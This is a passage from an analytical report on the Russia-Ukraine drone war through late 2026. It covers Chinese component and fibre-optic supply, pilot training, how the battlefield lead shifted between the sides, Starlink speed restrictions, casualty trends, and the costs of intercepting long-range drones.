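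China's commerce ministry began requiring export licences for some drone engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment in September 2023. The Russian and Ukrainian armies were both still buying Chinese components in 2026, but licensing allows Beijing to slow deliveries to one customer without announcing an embargo, and drone makers have little warning when it does.

Ukraine's dependence extends to services. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian attack drones. After three days, every mission that relied on the service had reportedly failed, and neither SpaceX nor the Pentagon had explained the change. More interceptors would not have solved the problem.

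### The price of a spool of cable

Optical fibre became a critical part because it defeats jamming. Russia adopted fibre-guided drones more widely than Ukraine. In late 2025 they made up 30 to 50 per cent of the FPV drones in some Russian units and about 15 per cent of Ukraine's. Both sides buy most of their fibre from China, often from the same suppliers.

By May 2026 the price of a 50-kilometre spool of cable had risen from around $300 to around $2,500. This raised the combined price of a $350 drone and its cable from about $650 to about $2,850, so $1 million now buys about 350 of these drones instead of about 1,540.

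A plain radio drone costs $2,333 per arrival, and one with terminal guidance costs $867. Dividing the price of a fibre-guided drone by either figure gives the share of fibre-guided drones that must arrive to match that cost.

| Cable | Drone with cable | Share that must arrive to match a plain radio drone | Share that must arrive to match a drone with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km, old price | $650 | 28% | 75% |
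| 50 km, new price | $2,850 | over 100% | over 100% |
| 10 km, old price | $410 | 18% | 47% |
| 10 km, new price | $850 | 36% | 98% |

At the new price, a drone with 50 kilometres of fibre-optic cable costs more per arrival than an average radio drone, even if every cable drone gets through. Shortening the cable to 10 kilometres makes the drone affordable again, but puts the crew at greater risk because they have to work much closer to the enemy. Terminal guidance looks better than cable of almost any length. Cable is still cost-effective where jamming is unusually heavy. If only 5 per cent of radio drones arrived, each arrival would cost $7,000, and the drone with 50 kilometres of cable would need a success rate of 41 per cent to match that.

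The reports agree more closely on the size of the increase than on the price. The Financial Times, relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, put fibre at nearly $30 a kilometre in November, or $1,500 for 50 kilometres, well below the May figure. The November price may be lower because it covers bare fibre rather than a finished spool. BlueBird Tech, a Ukrainian drone company, reported a tenfold rise, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations*.

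Part of the increase comes from builders of AI data centres, who need huge quantities of the same fibre. Monitor's *Podatkovni centri sprožili krizo tudi na bojišču v Ukrajini* (2026) ("Data centres have also triggered a crisis on the battlefield in Ukraine") describes Ukrainian firms competing with them as well as with Russia. Russia has secured 37 million miles (about 60 million kilometres) of cable, enough to supply an army using 50,000 fibre-guided drones a month, each with a 50-kilometre spool, for two years.

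In May the Kyiv Independent expected the shortage to hurt Russia more, because Russia used more cable. By November Russia was buying up Chinese fibre en masse and pushing Ukraine out of the market, according to 15min (*Rusija masiškai superka kinišką šviesolaidį dronams ir stumia iš rinkos Ukrainą*). Both accounts can be right, because a higher price hurts the heaviest user, but once supplies run short, the buyer who can pay for a large order gets them. Russia's size as a customer has given it an advantage here, and production totals leave out this kind of scale.

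### Pilots take longer than drones

Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs roughly three months to become minimally effective. At that pace, about 12,500 people are in training at any time, a heavy commitment for an army short of infantry. One Ukrainian pilot told Matlack and colleagues that reaching a good standard takes several months at a drone school, followed by six weeks to three months in combat.

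Ukraine built about 80 drones in 2025 for every pilot it trained that year, or fewer than two a week. Many of those pilots fly surveillance drones and many others trained earlier, so FPV pilots were probably not in short supply. Highly skilled pilots were scarcer, and they reach their targets at least twice as often as average ones. Raising the average success rate from 15 to 30 per cent would have added as many hits in 2025 as building another 4 million drones, without using more motors or cable.

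Pilots are also harder to replace than drones. Soldering a drone takes 45 minutes, so even 8 million a year would need only about 3,000 full-time workers to solder them. But when Russian forces kill an experienced crew, its replacements need months to become as good.

Russia has had more trouble finding people. It tried to recruit students for its new Unmanned Systems Forces but met only 16 per cent of its target in four months, Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator who studies the subject, told the Kyiv Independent. Putiata has reason to stress Russian failures, but it is plausible that educated young Russians stay away because they know how badly the army treats its soldiers and that a trained pilot may still be sent into an infantry assault.

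Ukrainian brigades have been able to recruit directly since October 2024, and some advertise for drone pilots and run their own schools. The 3rd Assault Brigade receives hundreds of applications a month. Volunteers who apply to a particular unit have a better idea of the job they will get, which may partly explain why Ukraine has found so many pilots while struggling to find infantry.

Russia also weakened some of its existing units as it expanded. Rubikon lowered its entry standards to grow and became less elite, according to the Kyiv Independent. Putting drone units under central command left many front-line brigades with fewer drones and operators of their own. Russia could meet its production target for FPV drones in 2026 and still have too few people in the right places to use them well.

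### What the United States would need

The United States was making about 100,000 combat drones a year in late 2025, one fortieth of Ukraine's output. Wages explain little of the gap for small drones. According to Steckler, an assembly worker earns about $500 a month in Ukraine and more than $5,000 in the United States, so 45 minutes of soldering costs roughly $2 in Ukraine and $23 in the United States. Other assembly and testing work, and the labour in domestically made parts, would add to the difference.

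Parts are the larger problem, because American rules restrict the use of Chinese components in weapons. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive" as a result. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, claims a smaller cost advantage of ten to one over European and American firms. At that ratio, a $500 drone would cost $5,000, and four million would cost $20 billion, about 2 per cent of the roughly $1 trillion the United States appropriated for defence in 2026. At a hundred to one, they would cost $200 billion, and a government is unlikely to spend that much on drones it expects to lose.

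Money alone would not produce the motors needed. Many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries and controllers, although the list is meant partly to exclude risky suppliers. The US Army aims to make and buy millions of drones within two to three years through a new programme called SkyFoundry. Steckler warns that the alternatives to Chinese components required to build that many do not yet exist.

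American forces would also need pilots. The Army's new course for small attack drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, and the Marine Corps offers courses of two to fifteen days. These courses may be enough to teach the basics in peacetime, but Ukrainian experience suggests graduates would need another two months or more before they were much use in a war.

### What output can replace

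High drone output has made up for shortages of shells and for poor accuracy, as long as there were crews to fly the extra drones. Firsov credits the number of Ukrainian drones with shrinking Russian assault groups from 30–50 soldiers at the start of the war to 2–4.

The same change reduces what each additional drone can achieve. Ukraine's figures for 2025 work out at 29 Russian casualties for every 100 drone strikes. By mid-November 2026 it had counted more than 2 million targets hit and more than 320,000 casualties, or about 16 per 100. Hits rose about two and a half times while casualties rose by a third. Part of the fall in casualties per strike comes from a narrower definition, since the 2026 figure covers only the dead and seriously wounded. But scattered soldiers also make poor targets, and crews with more drones can use them on less valuable ones.

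Ukraine lacked the infantry to close the gaps in its line, and more drones could not make up for that. Russia has millions of drones but still needs to recruit pilots. A peacetime stockpile of finished drones would be a poor substitute for the industry to make them, because enemy countermeasures could make the drones obsolete before they are used. Motors, batteries and fibre stay useful for longer, and trained pilots can switch to a new model. Ukraine took two years to raise its output from 800,000 drones to 4 million, and it could buy Chinese parts throughout. A country fighting China would have to achieve the same expansion without those parts.

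## How the lead in the drone war has changed hands

By late 2026 Russia and Ukraine were building FPV drones in similar numbers, but they had not always used them equally well. Ukraine was ahead early in the war, Russia closed much of the gap in 2025, and Ukraine was clearly ahead again by spring 2026. Production totals cannot explain these changes. A new drone gives one side an advantage only until the enemy fields a countermeasure, so a lead depends on how long that takes and how much of its own army the first side equips in the meantime.

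### Move and countermove

The sequence began in spring 2022, when Ukrainian troops used Chinese-made Mavic quadcopters bought in ordinary shops to find Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. Russia responded with large truck-mounted jammers. Ukrainian crews added signal amplifiers, second batteries and remote antennas, and by autumn the drones could fly 10.5 kilometres, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations.

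FPV drones arrived in early 2023 and let crews strike the targets they had found. The drones depended on a radio link that carried the pilot's commands to the drone and video back. A jammer drowns out one or both signals with noise. During 2023 jammers shrank from systems weighing several tons to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms, small enough for a soldier or a vehicle to carry. Jammer operators listened for the frequencies the drones were using and jammed them, so drone crews switched to new ones and the operators had to follow. Jamming can also cut off friendly radios and drones, so units have to coordinate it, sometimes platoon by platoon.

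While Ukraine held its early lead in FPV drones, Russia led in electronic warfare. At the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive, Russian jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, from 70 per cent to 6 per cent. Russia placed its most powerful jammers under army and fleet commanders. Ukraine concentrated its jamming near the front line and controlled it less centrally, which made it harder to coordinate.

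Some drones avoid radio altogether by using an optical fibre cable. They give off no radio signal for the enemy to detect, and they can follow a trench or enter a building without losing their link. The cable also makes them heavier, slower and harder to fly. Ukraine had experimented with fibre since 2022 but struggled to produce it in quantity. Russian forces saw the technology and began to expand production in November 2024. The first cables were 5 to 15 kilometres long, and some reports now put the longest Russian ones at 65 kilometres.

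Onboard guidance, which spread in 2025, gave drones another way round jamming. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that electronic warfare is increasingly ineffective against drones guided by fibre or onboard systems, so defenders have gone back to physical protection such as improvised armour, small arms and interceptor drones. Many drones still rely on radio, so jammers remain useful, and soldiers must now defend against all these types at once.

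### How long a lead lasts

David Kirichenko, a researcher who has spent time with Ukrainian units, estimates in Open Forum's *Brains v brutality* that a new battlefield technology lasted about seven months in 2022 before something replaced it. This lifespan fell to five or six months in 2023, three or four in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. He does not explain how he measured it, but the last figure is consistent with Davis's finding that each side often counters a change in electronic warfare within twelve weeks.

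The larger advantages have lasted much longer than six weeks.

| Advantage | Held by | Began | What weakened it | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop-bought drones that spotted columns | Ukraine | Spring 2022 | Truck-mounted jammers | A few months |
| FPV drones | Ukraine | Early 2023 | Portable jammers | Less than a year |
| Fibre-guided drones in quantity | Russia | November 2024 | Cable prices, by May 2026 | 18 months |
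| Starlink on drones, without Russian access | Ukraine | February 2026 | Speed limits from 14 October 2026 | 8 months |
| Light mid-range drones against supply routes | Ukraine | Spring 2026 | Unclear, but over by December 2026 | Less than 9 months |

The two sets of figures measure different things. A crew that changes frequency can expect the enemy to retune within weeks, and Kirichenko's estimate reflects many such small changes. Retuning a jammer does not help it block a signal sent through a cable, so Russia's advantage in fibre lasted until the cable became expensive. Russia's loss of Starlink was even harder to overcome because it had nothing similar to switch to.

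The last row rests on the judgment of one Ukrainian officer, cited by Kryzhanivska, that mid-range drones with warheads of up to 5 kilograms can no longer disrupt either side's supplies. Heavier drones now cause most of that disruption. He gives no reason, but a still from a video by Rubikon, Russia's specialist drone unit, shows an interceptor closing on a Hornet, the cheap mid-range drone that caused much of the damage Ukraine inflicted in the spring.

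Training is harder to speed up than changes in equipment. At the pace of early 2025, the equipment would have changed two or three times during an FPV pilot's three months of training. Kostiuk and colleagues therefore advise NATO armies to start training people early, and to teach them to improvise and modify equipment as well as to fly.

### How Ukrainian units shorten the cycle

In most Ukrainian units, the people who fly the drones also help modify them. Zagorodnyuk describes brigades with their own repair shops, stocks of parts and small production lines, and some with informal research teams. When a change works, other units hear about it through friends, messaging groups and volunteers, without waiting for orders from headquarters. The most competitive manufacturers stay in constant contact with the crews, which he thinks matters more than being near the front.

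Official approval has often been slower. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs Dignitas Ukraine, a non-profit that supplies the army with technology, told Kirichenko that her organisation invented a mobile drone-repair workshop in early 2023 and waited nine months for a certificate, although it had written the certification criteria itself. A workshop goes out of date more slowly than a radio, but on Kirichenko's figures, a drone that waited nine months in 2023 would have reached the front with technology that had already been replaced.

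Units and volunteers got round such delays by buying and adapting equipment themselves. This produced what Kirichenko calls a "zoo" of incompatible systems, which by 2025 had become a serious limit on the Ukrainian approach. A workshop's modification for one drone model may not fit the model another brigade flies.

The points that units earn for confirmed hits are meant to give the whole army some of this feedback. Officials can raise the reward for a type of target, such as enemy drone pilots, which gives crews a reason to go after it the same week. The defence ministry can also see from the videos which drones are working and buy more of them. Fedorov, then defence minister, said in January 2026 that Ukraine had, for the first time, verified battlefield data good enough to guide management decisions. Units can order weapons through an online platform that Kirichenko compares with Amazon.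 Russia has been trying to copy the approach.

Awarding points for hits can also steer money the wrong way. Andriy Dovbenko, founder of UK-Ukraine Tech Exchange, told Army Technology that nobody earns points for the lives saved by sensors that detect attacks on cities. Yaroslav Filimonov, who runs the jammer manufacturer Kvertus, said he saw no systemic bias that kept jamming units short of equipment, though they might also be expected to lose out. He may not want to criticise his customer, but he would have good reason to complain if the points were reducing his sales.

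### Rubikon and Russian scaling

Russia has relied more on the state to choose, build and distribute drones. In May 2024 President Putin put an economist, Andrei Belousov, in charge of the defence ministry, partly, in Kirichenko's view, because Russia had learned to value scaling. Rubikon became Russia's most capable drone unit. Once commanders in Moscow chose a weapon, as they did with fibre-guided drones, they could order it for large parts of the army at once.

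Russia has adapted quickly as well as on a large scale. By autumn 2025 it was mass-producing Supercam reconnaissance drones that detect an approaching interceptor and take evasive action. Dmitry Rogozin, a former Russian deputy prime minister who heads a military technology brigade called BARS-Sarmat, has argued for connecting front-line units directly to engineers and factories, which Ukrainian brigades already do.

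The central model has spread equipment better than skill, and Rubikon became less elite as it grew. Putiata, the Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that the brigades which lost their drone units to central command are the ones that have to attack and defend.

### The balance from year to year

Both sides made gains in 2024. Some of Ukraine's FPV drones received simple guidance software that raised hit rates against moving vehicles, and Russia began expanding its use of fibre-guided drones at the end of the year.

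In 2025 Russia caught up in several areas. Ukrainian soldiers told Kirichenko that they faced a growing mass of Russian drones. Rob Lee, the American analyst, thinks Russia closed the gap for a time, which partly explains the ground it took that year, but he adds, "I don't think they ever surpassed Ukraine". Kostiuk and colleagues, whose study runs to the end of 2025, concluded that Russia's faster scaling was giving it an advantage.

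Three months after that study appeared, the Kyiv Independent reported a significant shift in Ukraine's favour. The clearest sign was the growth of strikes on the Russian rear. President Zelensky said in early May that Ukraine was making four times as many strikes beyond 20 kilometres as in February. The Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, tracked attacks on nearly 80 Russian air-defence and electronic warfare systems in March and April. Kyle Glen, one of its investigators, said each loss made the next raid easier and the damage could cascade. According to Putiata, Russian forces now had to keep their depots at least 100 to 120 kilometres from the front, compared with 60 to 80 kilometres before. Longer supply routes use up more trucks and fuel, and give drone crews more road to watch.

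Putiata and Lee attribute the change to better Ukrainian tactics, Russia's mistakes as it expanded its drone forces, and its loss of Starlink. They do not cite output. Both countries raised theirs steeply in 2026, so neither is likely to have gained much of an advantage from it.

Ukraine does not lead in every kind of drone. In April Zagorodnyuk still judged Ukraine ahead in some areas and Russia in others. By November Russia's jet-powered drones were getting through to Ukrainian cities in growing numbers, while its infantry made little progress.

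### Whose satellites?

Starlink, which connects small, cheap terminals to SpaceX's satellites, is fast and very hard to jam. Russia lost nearly all access to it in February 2026, which Lee called a game changer. Ukraine kept its access, so its crews could fly by live video at ranges where Russian crews no longer could.

The way the cut-off worked also left Ukraine exposed. Kirill Lyukov, who heads the drone department at the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity that supplies the army, explained the speed limit in Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). After the block on Russian users, ordinary terminals lost their connection at an average of just over 70 kilometres an hour, which is too slow for most attack drones. Ukrainian forces could fly faster because they had special accounts on Starshield, SpaceX's military service. Anyone able to remove that exemption could therefore subject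 Ukraine to the limits meant for Russia.

On the night of 14 October 2026, a month before the disruption to interceptor crews described earlier, Ukrainian drones began losing their Starlink connections at speeds between 72 and 161 kilometres an hour. Militarnyi reports that SpaceX imposed the restriction at the request of the White House. The next day the threshold rose to 160 kilometres an hour. The restrictions apparently eased before returning in November, as Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026) reported. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, said that Starshield's use was up to the American government. Zelensky said the company had denied any restriction and blamed a technical fault, an explanation he did not believe.

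The reason for the Starlink limits is uncertain. Lyukov suspected a link to Washington's pressure on Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, though he did not rule out a software fault. He also noted that the limits could not directly affect those attacks, because Starlink does not work over Russia.

The restrictions are only a weak test of how much Ukraine's lead depended on satellites, because they slowed Ukraine's faster drones, whereas Russia had lost nearly all its access to Starlink. If Starlink had been the main cause of the lead, the front should have moved clearly in Russia's favour after mid-October. Russia lost slightly more ground than it took in October and took slightly more than it lost in November, a small shift in the expected direction. But Ukraine could still attack, and it retook about 61 square kilometres in three weeks of November. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands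 Ukraine's Third Army Corps, told Ukrainian media that the changes had affected military operations only briefly.

The effect on air defence was much greater. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that some of Ukraine's most widely used drones could fly only half as fast as before. Zelensky said interceptors lost contact with their operators above the speed limit and could not catch jet-powered drones, which were reaching electrical substations as a result. This kind of interference therefore looks like a serious threat to Ukraine's defence of its cities, but not to its advantage near the front.

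### Soldiers against drones

Fedorov reported that Ukrainian forces killed or seriously wounded 35,203 Russian soldiers in April 2026. DeepState, a Ukrainian monitoring group, found that Russia occupied another 141 square kilometres that month, which works out to about 250 casualties per square kilometre. Re: Russia had earlier estimated about 100 per square kilometre over a year, but its estimate included lighter wounds, so comparing the two figures understates the increase.

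The Kyiv Independent reported that Russia's losses in April already exceeded its recruitment, and losses have risen steeply since. October's total was 54,400, according to the Institute for the Study of War's daily report, carried in Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026). November's was more than 68,000. If Russia recruited no more soldiers in November than it lost in April, it fell about 33,000 short that month. The counts come from Ukraine's General Staff, and some of the seriously wounded will eventually return to duty. But the institute also assesses that Russia is recruiting too few people to replace its losses.

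Lee argues that Russian tactics depend on having many more soldiers than the defenders. Russian troops infiltrate a few at a time, so if three in ten survive the crossing, it takes about 27 to assemble a squad of eight, and if only one in ten survives, it takes 80. In Dominican Republic Post's *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, the retired Ukrainian colonel Konstantin Mashovets likewise said that Russian troops now advance only where they can keep up an almost continuous flow of infiltrators. He added that Ukrainian forces have become better at finding them.

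Saillofest (2026), in *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an* ("The Russian army's losses have doubled in a year"), finds that from January 2025 to November 2026 Russia's territorial results tended to be worse in the months when it lost more people. This correlation does not prove that the losses caused the poor results, since better Ukrainian defences would produce both, but it counts against the idea that Russia could succeed simply by accepting heavier casualties.

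### The front in December 2026

Sources disagree on who gained ground in November. The Institute for the Study of War credits Russia with a net gain of just under 20 square kilometres. Black Bird Group, which monitors the war, found that the area under Russian control shrank by 88 square kilometres that month and by 257 over three months (Костенко, 2026, *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* ["Ukraine's forces managed to retake 88 km² of territory in November"]). Andrei Marochko, a retired officer of the Russian-backed militia in Luhansk, claimed that Russia had taken about 300 square kilometres, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru.

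Observers disagree partly because they count different things. Marochko's figure covers only ground that Russia took. The institute's comparable figure is 196 square kilometres, and Russian troops had infiltrated more than a third of that area in earlier months. Monitors also have to decide who controls land where the two sides' positions are mixed, and a strict rule can turn a small gain into a small loss.

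Between March and November, Russia lost about 300 square kilometres more than it gained, according to the institute's figures. Over the summer, Ukraine retook at least 277 square kilometres around the town of Lyman alone. Russia had held 19 to 20 per cent of Ukraine at the start of the year, so its net loss was roughly a quarter of one per cent of the territory it occupied. Ukraine's lead in drones had stopped the Russian advance but had not brought Ukraine close to a breakthrough.

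Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, a weekly analysis of the front, judges that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has very likely culminated, meaning the attackers no longer have the strength to continue it. Recorded ground engagements fell from 179 a day to 147 in the last week of November. Russian troops had not gained a firm foothold in Dobropillia, the focus of many of their attacks.

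Some evidence from the same week points the other way. Russia gained 14 square kilometres north and north-east of Kharkiv and more than doubled its usual weekly gain on the approaches to Dobropillia and Druzhkivka, while Ukraine gained nothing. The ground was also starting to freeze, which makes vehicles easier to use, and the European Union had not approved the loan on which Ukraine's 2027 budget depends.

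### Does scaling decide?

Vitaliy Goncharuk, former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Kirichenko that "innovation is not the decisive factor" and that the real competition is over the ability to produce more. His best evidence is fibre-guided drones, which Ukraine tried first, but Russia gained the advantage by building them in quantity.

Whether scale or speed matters more should depend on how soon the enemy can respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that a workshop can field an improvement in two weeks, but only for a tenth of the army, while a central programme takes twelve weeks and equips everyone. If the enemy responds after six weeks, the workshop gives a tenth of the army four weeks of advantage, and the central programme delivers too late. If the response takes 78 weeks, about as long as Russia's advantage in fibre-optic drones lasted, the workshop provides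 an average of 7.6 weeks of advantage across the whole army and the central programme provides 66. The two approaches are equal when the response takes about 13 weeks. Ukraine's model suits the constant changes of frequency and software, while Russia's suits the less common inventions that stay useful for a year or more.

Goncharuk's argument fits 2025 better than 2026. Russia kept raising drone production, but it could not add good crews at the same rate, and it took drones from the brigades holding the line. If "scaling" means factory output, it does not explain Ukraine's recovery. It explains the recovery better if it also includes the spread of trained people and working methods through the army, but this report calls that spread adoption.

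Russia's larger army helped it advance in 2025, when Ukraine was short of infantry and the two sides' drone forces were closest to equal. By the autumn of 2026 Russia was losing soldiers faster than it could replace them and taking hardly any ground. Troop numbers seem to have mattered most when neither side had much of a lead in drones.

Superior technology explains less of the changes in the lead than one might expect, because each side soon copied most of what the other invented. The exception is Starlink, which Russia could not copy and was hurt by losing. But Ukraine does not control Starlink either, so a planner who wants this kind of advantage has to ask who owns the technology and whether the owner could withdraw it during a war.

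Speed of adoption fits the record best, but the argument is circular if the only evidence that a side adapted faster is that it is doing well. A fair test needs a measure that does not depend on how the fighting is going, such as the share of units that have a new weapon and crews trained to use it. In late 2025, fibre guided a much larger share of the FPV drones in some Russian units than of Ukraine's, which confirms that Russia was ahead in adopting it. Nobody has published comparable figures for terminal guidance or for Starlink terminals on drones, so the case that Ukraine adopted faster in 2026 still rests mainly on the judgement of people close to the war.

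## Long-range drones and the cost of shooting them down

Russia's advance on the ground stalled in 2026, but its attacks on Ukrainian cities grew. Terzi and Khomovska (2026) estimate that Russia launched more than 73,870 Shahed-type drones and 8,180 missiles at Ukraine between February 2022 and early 2026. Their history of Ukraine's air defence, written for the Snake Island Institute, draws on interviews with serving crews. At first Russia fired small salvos of missiles at air bases, radars and command posts, hoping to destroy the air defences. When that failed, it turned in the second half of 2022 to attacking the power grid and exhausting the defenders. By July 2026 a typical attack began with many hundreds of drones and decoys, according to a RUSI analysis described by Breaking Defense (2026).

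Ukraine shoots down most of these drones. What is harder is to keep doing so, month after month, at a price it can afford.

### Overloading a defence

An attacker saturates an air defence by sending more weapons at once than the defence can handle, the threshold in Hughes's salvo equation. Each interception needs a sensor to track the drone, a crew within range and someone to assign the drone to that crew, and keeps them all busy for some minutes. If 20 crews along a drone wave's route can each stop two drones before the wave passes, 20 drones out of 60 will get through, even if the crews have thousands of interceptors in store. Terzi and Khomovska therefore judge an air defence by its throughput, the number of targets it can deal with in a short time.

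On 13 May 2026, Russia tested how quickly Ukraine could stop drones. *Record drone barrage on Ukraine* (Markic, 2026) reports that Russia launched at least 753 between 8:00 and 18:30, or about 72 an hour, in eight or more waves, some of them by way of Belarus. Ukrainian forces stopped 710, and 36 reached their targets. Debris from the stopped drones fell in another 26 places.

Decoys make it cheaper to saturate air defences. Frontliner reports that they make up 35 to 40 per cent of the drones in large attacks. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) found a similar share over a whole month, when 3,065 of 5,131 drones were armed. Crews have to jam or shoot at every drone because each appears only as a point on the radar, Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, said in remarks carried by Ukrinform.

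Even so, large waves of drones have not overwhelmed the defences around Kyiv. Welsch (2026) finds in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII* that Ukraine stopped 90.1 per cent of drones overall in June 2026, but 93 to 96 per cent during the biggest attacks. Those attacks concentrated on the capital, while smaller ones were spread across regions that are harder to cover.

Ukraine ran short of Patriots, the only system that has consistently stopped ballistic missiles there. In major attacks, the share of ballistic missiles that Ukraine shot down fell from 44 per cent on 15 June to 17 per cent on 2 July and zero on 6 July. The 2 July attack killed 30 people in Kyiv. Defence against one type of weapon can be overloaded while defence against another improves, and a single interception rate for all weapons hides this difference.

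### What the cost-exchange ratio leaves out

The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender spends to stop an attacking weapon, divided by what the attacker spent on it. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million and a Shahed about $35,000, which gives a ratio of 114. Stopping the same drone with two interceptor drones at $2,300 each gives a ratio of 0.13, meaning the defender spends less than the attacker.

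An attack by 1,000 drones at $35,000 each would cost $35 million. If the defenders stopped 95 per cent, 50 would get through. Shooting down the other 950 would cost $4.4 million with two interceptor drones per kill, or $3.8 billion with one Patriot missile per kill.

Now suppose the attacker improves its drones, so that the same interceptors stop only 55 per cent. The number of drones getting through rises from 50 to 450, but the defenders' position looks better on cost alone. The cost ratio for each kill is still 0.13, and their bill falls to $2.5 million because they shoot down fewer drones.

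The table adds the damage, assuming for illustration that each drone that gets through causes $1 million worth. In the last row, the defenders use Patriots to stop 400 of the drones their interceptor drones missed.

| Weapons used | Share stopped | Cost of interceptors | Drones getting through | Damage | Total cost to defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drones | 95% | $4.4m | 50 | $50m | $54m |
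| Patriots | 95% | $3.8bn | 50 | $50m | $3.85bn |
| Interceptor drones | 55% | $2.5m | 450 | $450m | $453m |
| Interceptor drones, then Patriots | 95% | $1.6bn | 50 | $50m | $1.65bn |

How much a defender should spend to shoot down a drone depends on what the drone would have hit. At $1 million of damage per drone, the defender should spend up to $1 million to stop each of those 400, which is far more than an interceptor drone costs and far less than a Patriot. If each drone were about to destroy a $10 million transformer, a Patriot would be good value, provided the country had enough Patriots left to stop ballistic missiles. Decoys lower the amount worth spending, because some of the money goes on drones that would have done little harm. Even two interceptor drones cost more than a $2,500 decoy.

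Damage is much harder to price than missiles. EPIK's *Infrastructure mission kill* (2026) describes how Russian drones have closed bridges in Kyiv without destroying them, because traffic stops for safety inspections, power failures and air-raid alerts. According to Rushton's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia's jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (2026), Ukraine's economy minister, Oleksandr Kravchenko, put the cost of alerts at $45 million for each hour that businesses stop. An alert in one city does not halt the whole economy, so a typical alert presumably costs less. Still, an hour at the full rate would cost more than the 1,000 drones in the example, even if the defenders shot down every one.

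The example is also kind to the defender in leaving out the interceptors that missed, along with the radars, the crews and their training.

### Interceptor drones restore the balance

Ukraine stopped 80.2 per cent of Russian drones and missiles in December 2025. The rate rose every month that winter and reached 89.9 per cent in March, according to defence ministry figures (Hubina 2026, *Ukrainian air defence intercepted almost 92% of drones during large-scale attacks*). Much of the improvement came from interceptor drones. By late February they accounted for about three in ten of Ukraine's drone kills, according to Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who commands the unmanned air defence units (Romanenko 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). Their crews flew nearly 55 per cent more sorties in March than in February (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi 2026, *A war of drones*).

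The interceptors depend on a network that finds their targets. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no antidote to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes how radars, acoustic sensors tuned to the sound of a piston engine, and optical and infrared cameras locate a drone and track its course. A crew then launches a small electric quadcopter towards it, and onboard software steers the last part of the flight. The software reduced the skill that crews needed, so Ukraine could add crews faster.

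The largest test came on 13 and 14 May, when Russia used 1,567 drones and 56 missiles. President Zelensky, quoted by Ukrinform, said Ukraine stopped 94 per cent of the drones and 73 per cent of the missiles, which means about 94 drones and 15 missiles got through. In NV's *Ukrainian air defenses held against 1,500-strong saturation drone attack*, Beskrestnov, then an adviser to the defence ministry, said the missiles did most of the damage. One cruise missile brought down part of a Kyiv apartment block, in an attack that killed at least 12 people.

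Beskrestnov credited interceptor drones with just over 30 per cent of the kills. If nothing had replaced them, roughly 540 drones would have got through instead of 94. That is an upper limit, since guns and jammers would have stopped some of the drones that the interceptors shot down.

Russia was also getting less from its long-range drones. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), a German political foundation that co-publishes Welsch's monitor, reports that Russia launched 14 per cent more of them in May than in April, but the number that got through fell from 722 to 634. In June it fell again, to 571.

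These figures depend heavily on Ukraine's air force, which has reason to report success. Visible damage offers a partial check. Welsch counted 485 objects hit by drones in June, somewhat fewer than the 571 drones the air force said it had missed. If the air force had greatly overstated its kills, the number of objects hit should have been well above 571.

### Russia makes its drones faster

Russia received its first jet-powered drone, the Geran-3, in early 2025. Meduza describes it as an ordinary Geran-2 with a small Chinese jet engine in place of the piston one. It flew at 300 to 350 kilometres an hour, about twice as fast as the Geran-2, but had a shorter range and a smaller warhead. The later Geran-4 and Geran-5 belong to a group of weapons that EPIK says fly at up to 600 kilometres an hour. Harasym and colleagues report that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and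 1,500 in July. By August they made up as many as two-thirds of the drones in some attacks (Rozouvan, 2026, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*).

Faster drones leave less time for every step of an interception. A drone flying at 185 kilometres an hour takes 16 minutes to cover 50 kilometres, and one flying at 600 takes five. Against faster drones, each crew can engage fewer per wave and protect a smaller area. An interceptor also has to be faster than its target to catch it from behind. An engineer working on interception told Rushton that the Geran-5 flies 150 kilometres an hour faster than the Geran-4, so his teams are trying to meet it head-on, which is much harder.

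*Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) describes the main danger as jet-powered drones getting past the cheap layer of defence that makes the rest affordable. Expensive missiles can still bring them down. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026) puts the cost of stopping one at about $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon.

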